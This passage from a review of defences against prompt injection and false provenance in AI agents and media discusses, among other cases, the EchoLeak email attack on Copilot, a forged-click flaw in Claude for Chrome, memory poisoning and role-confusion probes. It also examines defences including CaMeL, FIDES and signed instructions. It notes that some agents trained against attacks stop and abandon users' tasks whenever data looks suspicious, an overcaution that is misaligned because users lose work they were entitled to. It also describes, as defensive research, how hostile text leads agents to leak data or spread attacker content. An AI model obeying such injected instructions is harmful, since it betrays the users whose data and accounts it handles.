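The defence works worst on models that cite readily. Even without an attack, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often cited documents that had less influence than others, so a large gap in influence was not a sign of manipulation. The defence caught no laundering when its threshold was based on these models' ordinary answers, and it raised false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers when the threshold was zero. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an attacker who adapted to the defence increased laundering from 13% to 21%, and 12% remained after the defence was applied.

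### Citation manipulation in MITRE ATLAS

The research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which has included citation manipulation since March 2025. The entry lists three variants: giving the wrong citation, making up a citation, and giving the right citation for data that the attacker supplied. *CiteShade* attributes a fourth variant, "authority bias", to the catalogue, but the entry does not contain it.

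MITRE added the entry along with a case study from the security company Zenity. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes how a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gave the attacker's account number and referred to a reputable file. The case relied on prompt injection, but it demonstrated a false answer with a trusted citation in a commercial product before *CiteShade* did.

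The two checks would deal with the variants as follows.

| Variant | Support check | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | Catches it if the cited document lacks the claim | Catches it if another document had more influence |
| Made-up citation | Catches it, because there is no document to read | Has no cited document to remove |
| Right citation, attacker's data | Passes it | Passes it if the cited document had the most influence |

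In the third variant, the citation correctly names the document that contains the false claim and shaped the answer, as happened when research agents cited the altered Reddit pages. Detecting this variant requires evidence about the document itself, such as who was able to write it or whether independent sources agree.

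## Instructions that arrive through trusted channels

Unlike a false claim, which can change a model's answers, a hostile instruction can change its actions. This matters most for agents, which can send mail, edit files and make payments. An agent that reads a hostile command on a web page may carry it out as if the user had asked for it, which is an example of prompt injection. Models' main built-in protection is the role tag, which labels the source of text, combined with training on which tags to obey.

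### One stream of text divided by tags

A model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, in which role tags mark where the developer's instructions, the user's messages, fetched web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning each begin. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, concludes that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by its source.

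The software that runs the model writes the tags that mark each channel. Someone who controls a web page can choose every word on it but should not be able to change the tag around it. Developers therefore train models to rank the channels. The model should put the developer's instructions above the user's, and it should use text from a tool as information but never follow instructions in it.

This ranking determines which instructions a model should follow, not which claims it should accept. A model should not treat a weather service's output as instructions, but that output may be the best available evidence about the weather. A model that followed the ranking perfectly could still repeat a false claim from a page.

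Even a correct tag identifies only the last step in a text's history. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, defines the user role as input from end users or "a catch-all for data" that someone wants to give the model. Developers can also put the assistant's tag on messages that the model never wrote.

### Written rules on which channels to obey

The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The October 2025 version has the following levels.

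| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message |
| Developer | The developer of the application, or a default in the Model Spec |
| User | The end user, or a default in the Model Spec |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, the assistant's own earlier messages, quoted text, images and other media |

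A model should ignore instructions in the bottom row unless someone with authority has delegated that authority to them. For example, a user might tell an agent to follow the steps on a company's internal wiki. The Model Spec covers the case where an intruder has altered that page. The page formally has the user's authority, but the model should notice that some steps would weaken the company's security and ask before acting.

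Pasted text causes a similar problem. Unquoted text in a user's message has the user's authority, even if the user copied it from a website without reading it closely. The text's provenance is laundered because the tag correctly identifies the user as the sender but doesn't show where the text came from. OpenAI tells models to ask for confirmation before any potentially damaging action when an instruction's provenance is unclear, which works only if the model notices the problem.

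OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of channels fundamentally unchanged between the two versions. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk. The revision also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it.

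OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds guidance on memory, files and tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred about the user, and that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. In one example, an agent that pays invoices automatically asks the user first when the bank details have changed. This precaution is sensible because the agent doesn't have to decide whether the new details are genuine. Cornelißen also notes that these are targets, which OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully meet.

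Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train Claude. It distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should act on, from everyone and everything else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the companies that build on Claude, and users. Documents, search results, tool outputs and other AI agents ordinarily are not principals, so Claude should treat an instruction inside an email only as information about what the email contains. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

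Users' claims about themselves are harder to handle, because many are true and relevant. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* discusses a user who claims to be a nurse. It argues that people will discover which claims get them the answer they want and will tell others. A model should therefore trust such a claim only when it comes with signals that are hard to fake, such as a long and consistent chat history. The essay also raises the concern that publishing the constitution makes it easier to pose as an Anthropic developer.

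Suppose 80% of nurses who ask a certain question mention their job. If the share of other people who ask it and falsely claim to be nurses rises from 4% to 40%, the claim's likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2. A rule for weighing identity claims therefore has to work even when users know it and can lie to exploit it.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model might obey a command on a web page because it recognizes that the text came from a tool but obeys anyway, or because it internally represents the text as coming from the user. Earlier studies moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same, but output alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the models instead.

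They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. Training a probe on real conversations would have been misleading, because text under the user's tag also sounds like a user. The researchers instead took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. For each token *t* it then gives a score such as

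Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

where *hₜ* is the model's internal activity at that token. A score of 90% means that the activity looks very much like the activity that a real user tag produces.

The probes worked on a conversation about gardening, although they had not been trained on any dialogue. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%, because its style produced the same internal signal as the tag.

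They next tested text whose style doesn't match its tag. They took text from 200 real conversations, put the users' words under a tool tag, and ran them through four open-weight models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The Userness of this text was between 76% and 88%, when it would have been close to zero if the tag had determined the role. The score for "tool" never exceeded 20%. In one model, changing the tag from user to tool lowered Userness only from 88.2% to 85.2%.

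Models gave weight to invented registries in *Whose Facts Win?*, where they had no genuine label to check. Here, software had given them a genuine, correct label, but it had little effect on how they represented the text.

To test whether this confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which misstated who had written the command. They measured the Userness of the command alone and recorded whether the agent obeyed. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

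The score still predicted success when the researchers compared versions that claimed the same source, so it measures more than the presence of a false label. This does not prove causation, because the surrounding text could have raised the score and separately made the agent more compliant. Further evidence comes from the researchers' own attack, which exploited role confusion and succeeded in about 60% of attempts against models that resisted nearly all standard attacks.

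They conclude that models resist prompt injection by memorising known attacks rather than by perceiving roles. This goes somewhat further than their measurements. The probes show that style outweighs tags in four mid-sized models, and the researchers leave larger models to future work. A model could also represent a command as the user's and still refuse it because the action looks dangerous. That would be a real defence, but the model would then have to be just as suspicious of the user's own requests.

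Role confusion can also weaken a genuine instruction. The probes' score for "system" fell steadily the further a token was from the start of the input, and inserting system tags did not change this. This may explain an earlier finding that long system prompts lose some of their priority, since the model no longer represents the later parts as system text.

### Routes into a trusted channel

Some attacks can work even when the model heeds every tag, because the hostile text enters through a channel that the model should trust under its rules, or through one that users trust.

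Tool descriptions are an example. According to the Model Spec, a system or developer message lists the model's tools and describes what each one does. The description therefore appears in a message that has authority, even though the tool's output has none. If an outside company supplied the tool, the model may receive that company's words labeled as the developer's. A developer who adds a tool is therefore vouching for its description as well as its function.

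The software that connects models to tools can fail too. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. The way the framework matched the model's output to tools let injected text run unauthorised code. A test of the model alone would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the surrounding software.

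An attack can last longer if an agent stores it in memory. The agent may read a hostile page once, save text from it, and weeks later read that text as part of its own notes. Cross describes research in which injected text corrupted an agent's long-term memory and the false context persisted across sessions. Closing the original route does not remove what the agent has already stored. The October 2026 rule about separating users' statements from inferences could limit the damage, but only if the memory still records which is which.

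Shared documents and mail carry the name of a person or organisation, and people trust that name. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. An email with hidden text could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the recipient clicking on or approving anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

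The sender in such a case can be a stranger because the assistant searches the whole mailbox, but mail from a known contact would be more convincing. Cross reports that, in simulated environments, OpenAI's testers found injected text that made agents pursue an attacker's goal and copy the text into their email replies, files and Slack posts. In a real office, the next reader would receive the attacker's text from a colleague's actual account, so checking the sender's address would not help.

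*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that the security firm Manifold Security published in July 2026. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when it registered a click, but did not check that a person had made it. Another browser extension could fake a click and cause Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

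EchoLeak and the Chrome flaw need different remedies. In EchoLeak, Copilot should have treated the hostile email as data, so a model that followed the ranking of channels could have resisted it. In Chrome, other software forged the user's request before the model became involved. Better training in role perception would not have fixed that, because the assistant had already accepted the request as the user's.

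### Training models to resist

Developers train models on examples of prompt injection, increasingly ones generated by other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that searches for weaknesses so that OpenAI can fix them before wider deployment. OpenAI also says that its latest models had already reached near-perfect scores on the commonly used robustness tests. Such scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle attacks that the tests do not contain.

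Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, released in October 2026, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user gives the hostile command. For indirect attacks, which arrive in documents, mail or web pages, the rates were 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for the related GPT-6 Luna. The indirect figures come from a research blog, CellCog, and its reading of OpenAI's system card, so they are less direct evidence than a published table.

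A resistance rate of 97.13% means that about one attack in 35 succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts, and a 95% chance in about 100. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an attack that the model detects may never work, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts. The published rate is also an average over a particular set of attacks, and real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that set.

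Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers who adapted their attacks routinely reached success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Those models are older than GPT-6 Sol, so the figure should not be applied to it, but it shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still fail against a determined person.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, which suggests that the number of attacks used to train a model's defences can be misleading. The researchers ran two automated attack programs against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

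| | Larger collection | Smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks available for training | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst result | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, and the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a program found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse the trick with different wording, so thousands of such attacks may teach a model little more than a few would. The program's checks for variety measured only the wording.

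The result compares two trained models with each other, so it does not show that training made either one weaker than the original. The two collections also came from different programs, so they differed in more than size. The test used only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, and the 20-point gap amounts to eight tasks. One can reasonably conclude that the number of attacks is a poor measure of a defence, but not that a larger collection from the same program would do harm.

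The same researchers developed a training method called PIPETTE, which looks for attacks that use different techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for. On a public set of everyday agent tasks, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

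The check is promising because it doesn't require the agent to identify who wrote the text. If the user asked for a summary of a web page, forwarding private files doesn't help with that, whoever gave the order. The check is less useful when hostile text alters a detail of the task the user requested. If the user asked the agent to pay a supplier, making a payment serves that request, but hostile text can still direct the money to the wrong account.

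Resistance can also make an agent less useful. Zorz notes that agents trained with standard methods may learn to stop whenever data looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. PIPETTE avoided this in the reported test. With no attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. Ye and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because a model that cannot tell who made a request has to treat legitimate requests with suspicion too.

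Ye and colleagues would prefer to make the model represent roles correctly. Other researchers have tried repeating the source marking throughout a passage, or adding a signal for the role to the numbers that represent each token. Ye and colleagues propose using role probes to test whether these methods change how the model represents roles or only train it to refuse more patterns, but they have not run these tests.

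Developers can also limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. Willison warns that data theft becomes easy when an agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. In June 2026 OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that disables live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Users lose some of the product's most useful features, but the protection does not depend on the model recognising a hostile instruction.

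## Trust labels kept by software outside the model

Even if a model misreads role tags, the program around it can keep its own record of where each piece of text came from. Information-flow control does this for all the data in a system and uses the record to decide what each item may affect. Computer scientists have worked on the technique since the 1970s, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places several recent defences for AI agents in that tradition.

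In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, software labels each input by the channel it came through, for instance as trusted or untrusted, and gives every result the lowest trust level among its inputs. The model cannot change these labels. It can propose any action, but before the agent uses a tool, the software compares the labels with the trust level that the tool requires, and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

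The second step has a compact form. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where ⊔, the "join", selects the more restrictive label. Trusted ⊔ untrusted is therefore untrusted.

### A stranger's email and a payment

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarise her new mail and then to pay her electrician £200. One of the emails is from a stranger. The payment tool accepts only trusted calls.

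| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for a summary | Trusted | It came through the user's channel |
| The mail tool returns the stranger's email | Untrusted | Anyone can send her mail |
| The model reads the email and writes a summary | Untrusted | The summary derives from the email |
| Dana asks for the payment | Trusted | It came through the user's channel |
| The model proposes the payment | Untrusted | The model's input still contains the email |

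The software compares the last label with the tool's requirement, then blocks the payment or requires Dana's approval. It does this even if the email was harmless, because it doesn't evaluate the email's content.

To avoid blocking payments that Dana wants, the software can store the email in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary. The planning model's input stays trusted, so the payment goes through if the account number comes from Dana's address book. If the number comes from the email, it keeps the email's label and the software blocks the payment. This prevents a payment to an altered account number in the email, which a check on whether the action serves the user's request could miss.

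Labels can also record who may read an item. In an example from Microsoft that involves no attacker, Alex's assistant reads a sales preview from Priya and a question from Marco. Only people who could read both emails may read a reply based on them ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the assistant cannot send the reply to Marco on its own.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

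A planning model receives the request but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, uses a quarantined model to extract the address, and sends the reminder. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with "capabilities", which record the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call.

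Willison had proposed the pair of models in 2023, and the CaMeL paper showed that the pair alone is not enough, because the email might give a false address and the planning model would use it without seeing it. With capabilities, the interpreter records that the address came from an email, and a policy can require a known address or the user's approval.

Willison quotes the designers' statement that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Later tests support this for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But without an attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The rerun used an adapter to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have affected CaMeL's score.

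Some of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, therefore added a description of each tool's output format. CaMeL still lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

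CaMeL also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The increase was far larger for agents that operate a computer's screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported about 13,000 output tokens without a defence and 456,000 with CaMeL. The planning model had to write long programs that allowed for everything the screen might show. The defended agent also had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the difference.

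### Labels that disappear between agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one agent may include text from a database in its request to another, which then treats the whole request as its user's words. This launders the text's provenance. They proved that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool, if users can ask for tool results to be passed on.

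Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keep their labels when they move to the next agent. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the additional loss of completed tasks averaged 3.2 points.

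These averages depend mostly on two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers say this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's strength. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the results show that CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions but do not test rules about the data it uses, such as an account number.

### FIDES

CaMeL completes its plan before any data arrive, so it is unsuitable for a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one step at a time.

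Software labels each field of a tool result, such as an email's subject or body. If a field's label is more restrictive than the conversation's, the software hides the field in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, send it to a quarantined model or inspect it. Inspecting an untrusted variable makes the whole conversation untrusted. A policy engine checks every tool call against the labels.

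The design also allows the quarantined model to return a restricted answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, too little to contain a command. A policy can therefore let the agent act on it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When FIDES's policy checks were switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, about as many as against a simple method that removes tools the task doesn't need. The policy checks therefore provide the guarantee, and hiding text mainly helps the agent complete tasks while following them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

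| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Many of the lost tasks are ones the policy is meant to stop. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Using o1, a more capable model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. FIDES also takes extra turns because each question to the quarantined model is a separate call. The researchers had not tried to make it efficient.

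FIDES's perfect security score on AgentDojo depends on how the labels were chosen. AgentDojo doesn't include trust labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company installing FIDES has no such list of attacks to work from. The result shows that the rules hold when the labels are right, but not how often people would label their data correctly.

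### Fewer approvals and earlier checks

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to the usual way of counting lost tasks because it compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, needs a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore also counted approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, the same agent with information-flow control needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

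The paper's own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and shows the planning model the labels and policies so it can avoid plans the software would block. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, one endorsement makes the email trusted and replaces ten separate approvals. A careless endorsement would do more damage than a careless approval, since it covers everything the agent later does with the email. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work, but suggest showing users the labels and origin of the data.

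*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) moves some checks to before the plan runs. Its software converts CaMeL's program into a diagram of every path the program could take and tests rules against all of them. For example, a rule can forbid payments with an untrusted recipient or amount, or require an approval before a particular action. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan before any tool is called. The diagram simplifies loops, so the software may reject some safe plans.

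### Systems available to developers

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and on labels in the results that GitHub's own tools return.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on software projects, remove low-trust text before the model sees it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes trust levels based on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has accepted the content. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then content from outside contributors. In public projects, GitHub by default hides everything below the level of members and collaborators. A maintainer can raise an outsider's comment to that level with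 a tag. The default suits an agent that edits code, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public needs a lower setting.

### Signed instructions

A signature lets software check who issued an instruction before the model reads it. An early proposal, *Signed-Prompt* (2024), replaced authorised commands with secret strings that a model learned to recognise, so the protection still depended on the model. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes digitally signing the separate parts of a prompt. In *A2AS* (2025), software checks a hash of each prompt and can reject one that has changed.

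In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) add a signed record of the earlier prompts each prompt derives from. They report detecting every attack in a test covering six categories, with no false alarms. An independent test would be stronger evidence, because they chose the attacks themselves as representative and Rajagopalan works for a security company.

Other designs sign what the agent reads. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), software signs each tool's result and drops a later call if a signature that call relies on is missing or invalid. *MemLineage* (2026) signs an agent's stored memories and tracks which ones derive from untrusted text. The software can then refuse an action that depends on such a memory.

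*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) shows why the check has to be outside the model. When given a fake record of authorisation, three GPT models attempted a forbidden action in at least 99.4% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The software that ran the tools required a valid signed token and rejected every attempt. It still carried out 97.5% to 98.2% of the deletions that had real authorisation.

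A signature protects an instruction only after it is signed. If an agent misreads a request and signs its own version, it passes on the mistake with a valid signature. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which studies requirements that one agent hands to another, therefore recommends checking quotations against the original request and asking the user to confirm the list of requirements when the stakes are high. It also notes that agents cannot summarise a signed list, because any change invalidates the signature. Having a model do the checking instead used as many resources and led to a violation rate 20.1 points higher under attack.

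Payment systems are also starting to use signed instructions. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a signed "mandate" records what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The user can approve a particular purchase or, in AP2's autonomous mode, set limits and let the agent complete a purchase later within them. The payment processor can check the mandate without knowing what else the agent has read. But a mandate to pay a named firm £200 does not show that the firm did the work.

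### Truth, stolen accounts and mixed inputs

Like the trust levels in *Utility Under Attack*, these labels do not show whether content is true, and false content can do harm without triggering any action. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model write a wrong summary, which the agent would then send as planned. They reply that a stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but the agent could then no longer send summaries of strangers' mail. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method can replace human approval only as protection against attacks, because models also misunderstand requests and invent facts.

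Stolen accounts are harder to deal with, because software assigns the label by account. GitHub Next states that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the system will still label the intruder's comments as approved. The false post on the SEC's account would likewise have carried the SEC's label. Signatures have the same weakness if an intruder obtains the key, and they don't show whether the signing machine was running the right software. GitHub's designers say other layers limit the damage, including a network firewall, an isolated environment for the agent and restrictions on what it can publish. These layers can contain a harmful action but don't correct any false belief the agent has formed.

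The rule that one untrusted input lowers the trust label of the whole result is safe but often too strict. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that once an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the report. The designers are considering labels that cover single messages or expire when the software condenses the conversation. They also acknowledge the opposite problem, that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats it as trusted. They have asked users whether to reverse that default.

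Hiding untrusted text in variables is the main remedy for over-strict labels, although *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the overhead of such methods as an open problem. Another approach, which Costa and colleagues describe but do not use, is to find which messages influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone. If the stranger's email did not influence Dana's payment, the new response could keep a trusted label. A system might also upgrade a document's label after a detector finds no hostile instructions in it. Costa and colleagues advise caution because the guarantee would then depend on a detector that can be wrong.

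## Signed records of where images and video come from

An agent's software can label an image by the channel it came through, but most of the image's history happened before it arrived. A Content Credential is a signed record of that history, usually stored inside the media file. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. C2PA released version 2.4 of its standard in April 2026 and reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials.

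### From the camera to the validator

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the standard. Under the C2PA (2026) technical specification, the camera assembles "assertions", which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location and that the camera created the file. One assertion contains a hash of the picture. The camera lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim with its secret key, and stores everything in the image file. Later changes to the picture or the record are therefore detectable.

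The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program. The program checks the camera's record, notes the result, and adds a second record with its own list of actions, a new hash and its own signature. The camera's record stays in the file, but only the newest hash matches the cropped picture. A reader without the original file can still check the camera's signature, but has to rely on the editing program for the link between the original and the cropped version.

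Finally, a program called a validator checks that the record has the right format, that the signature and hash are valid, and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trust list. C2PA's own list covers certificates for hardware and software, so the signature normally identifies a product, such as a camera, rather than the person who used it.

### What a valid result means

A valid result means that a listed signer signed the provenance statements and that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since. The check does not establish whether the statements are true, according to *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025). In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, likewise write that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

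The standard's vocabulary can suggest more than this. Its glossary defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that anyone can verify as free from tampering, so a signed photograph of a staged scene would count as authentic. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026) use the word for whether content truthfully represents real events. They complain that promotional material and C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

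The study by Golaszewski and colleagues is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the system. They identify two security claims in the standard, that validators can detect tampering with the record and that they can detect changes to the hashed parts of the file. They add three goals they consider essential. Validators should detect a change to any part of the file, agree with the signing device about the timestamp, and agree with one another. The researchers conclude that the standard and its implementations meet none of the five.

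A single successful attack is enough to show that a system fails a security goal. The study therefore shows what a forger could do, but it doesn't measure how many false records are in circulation.

### Records lost in sharing

The most common failure is the loss of the record, which requires no forger. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that sending a signed image as a Facebook message and downloading it again removes the record. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt records. Platforms also resize and compress images, which changes the hash, so a platform that kept the record would still have to add a signed record of its own changes.

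A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose 30% of real news photographs have a record when published, and 10% of those records survive sharing. Then 97% of real photographs reach the reader without one. If fakes never have a record, a missing record has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which lowers the probability that a picture is real from 50% to 49.2%. If 90% of real photographs had records and all of them survived, the ratio would be 0.1 and the probability would fall from 50% to 9.1%.

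Wider adoption of signed records would make a missing record more informative, but it would also make authentic pictures without one look suspicious. Young and colleagues raise this concern about people who film human rights abuses without access to signing tools.

C2PA offers two ways to recover a lost record. A watermark, a machine-readable signal placed in the picture, can hold an identifier that points to a copy of the record in an online store. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the picture's appearance, and software can search a database for similar codes. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them. Guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies (NSA, 2025) describes the same two methods.

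Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the record, the watermark and the fingerprint. Twenty gave high confidence, either because the record in the file passes every check or because a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash exactly matches the file. A resized photograph fails the exact match. A watermark may still lead to its record, but it cannot show that nobody altered the picture. Young and colleagues advise reserving such results for forensic investigators rather than showing them to the public. For pictures that have passed through social media, a recovered record is therefore more useful as a lead for investigators than as a way for readers to check the picture.

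### True signatures over false or incomplete statements

The standard lets a signer leave part of a file, called an "exclusion range", out of the hash. This allows a photographer to delete a location later for privacy, for example. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS location in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a certified validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without a warning. The signature was genuine but didn't cover the location. The researchers suggest protecting the whole file and handling deletions with additional signatures.

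The date has a similar weakness. Golaszewski and colleagues used formal methods, describing the protocol mathematically and searching for every way it could run if an attacker could intercept and replace messages but not break the cryptography. They found that the signing device and the validator can finish with different trusted timestamps. The device's signature protects the picture, and an outside authority's timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a real image, and validators displayed the new date with no indication that it might not be the original.

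A trusted timestamp shows only that a file existed at a certain time. A genuine timestamp added after a photograph was taken can therefore mislead a reader who takes it for the date of the photograph. Wrong dates can do serious harm, and Young and colleagues give the example of an old catastrophe that appears to be happening now.

### Signers that a validator should reject

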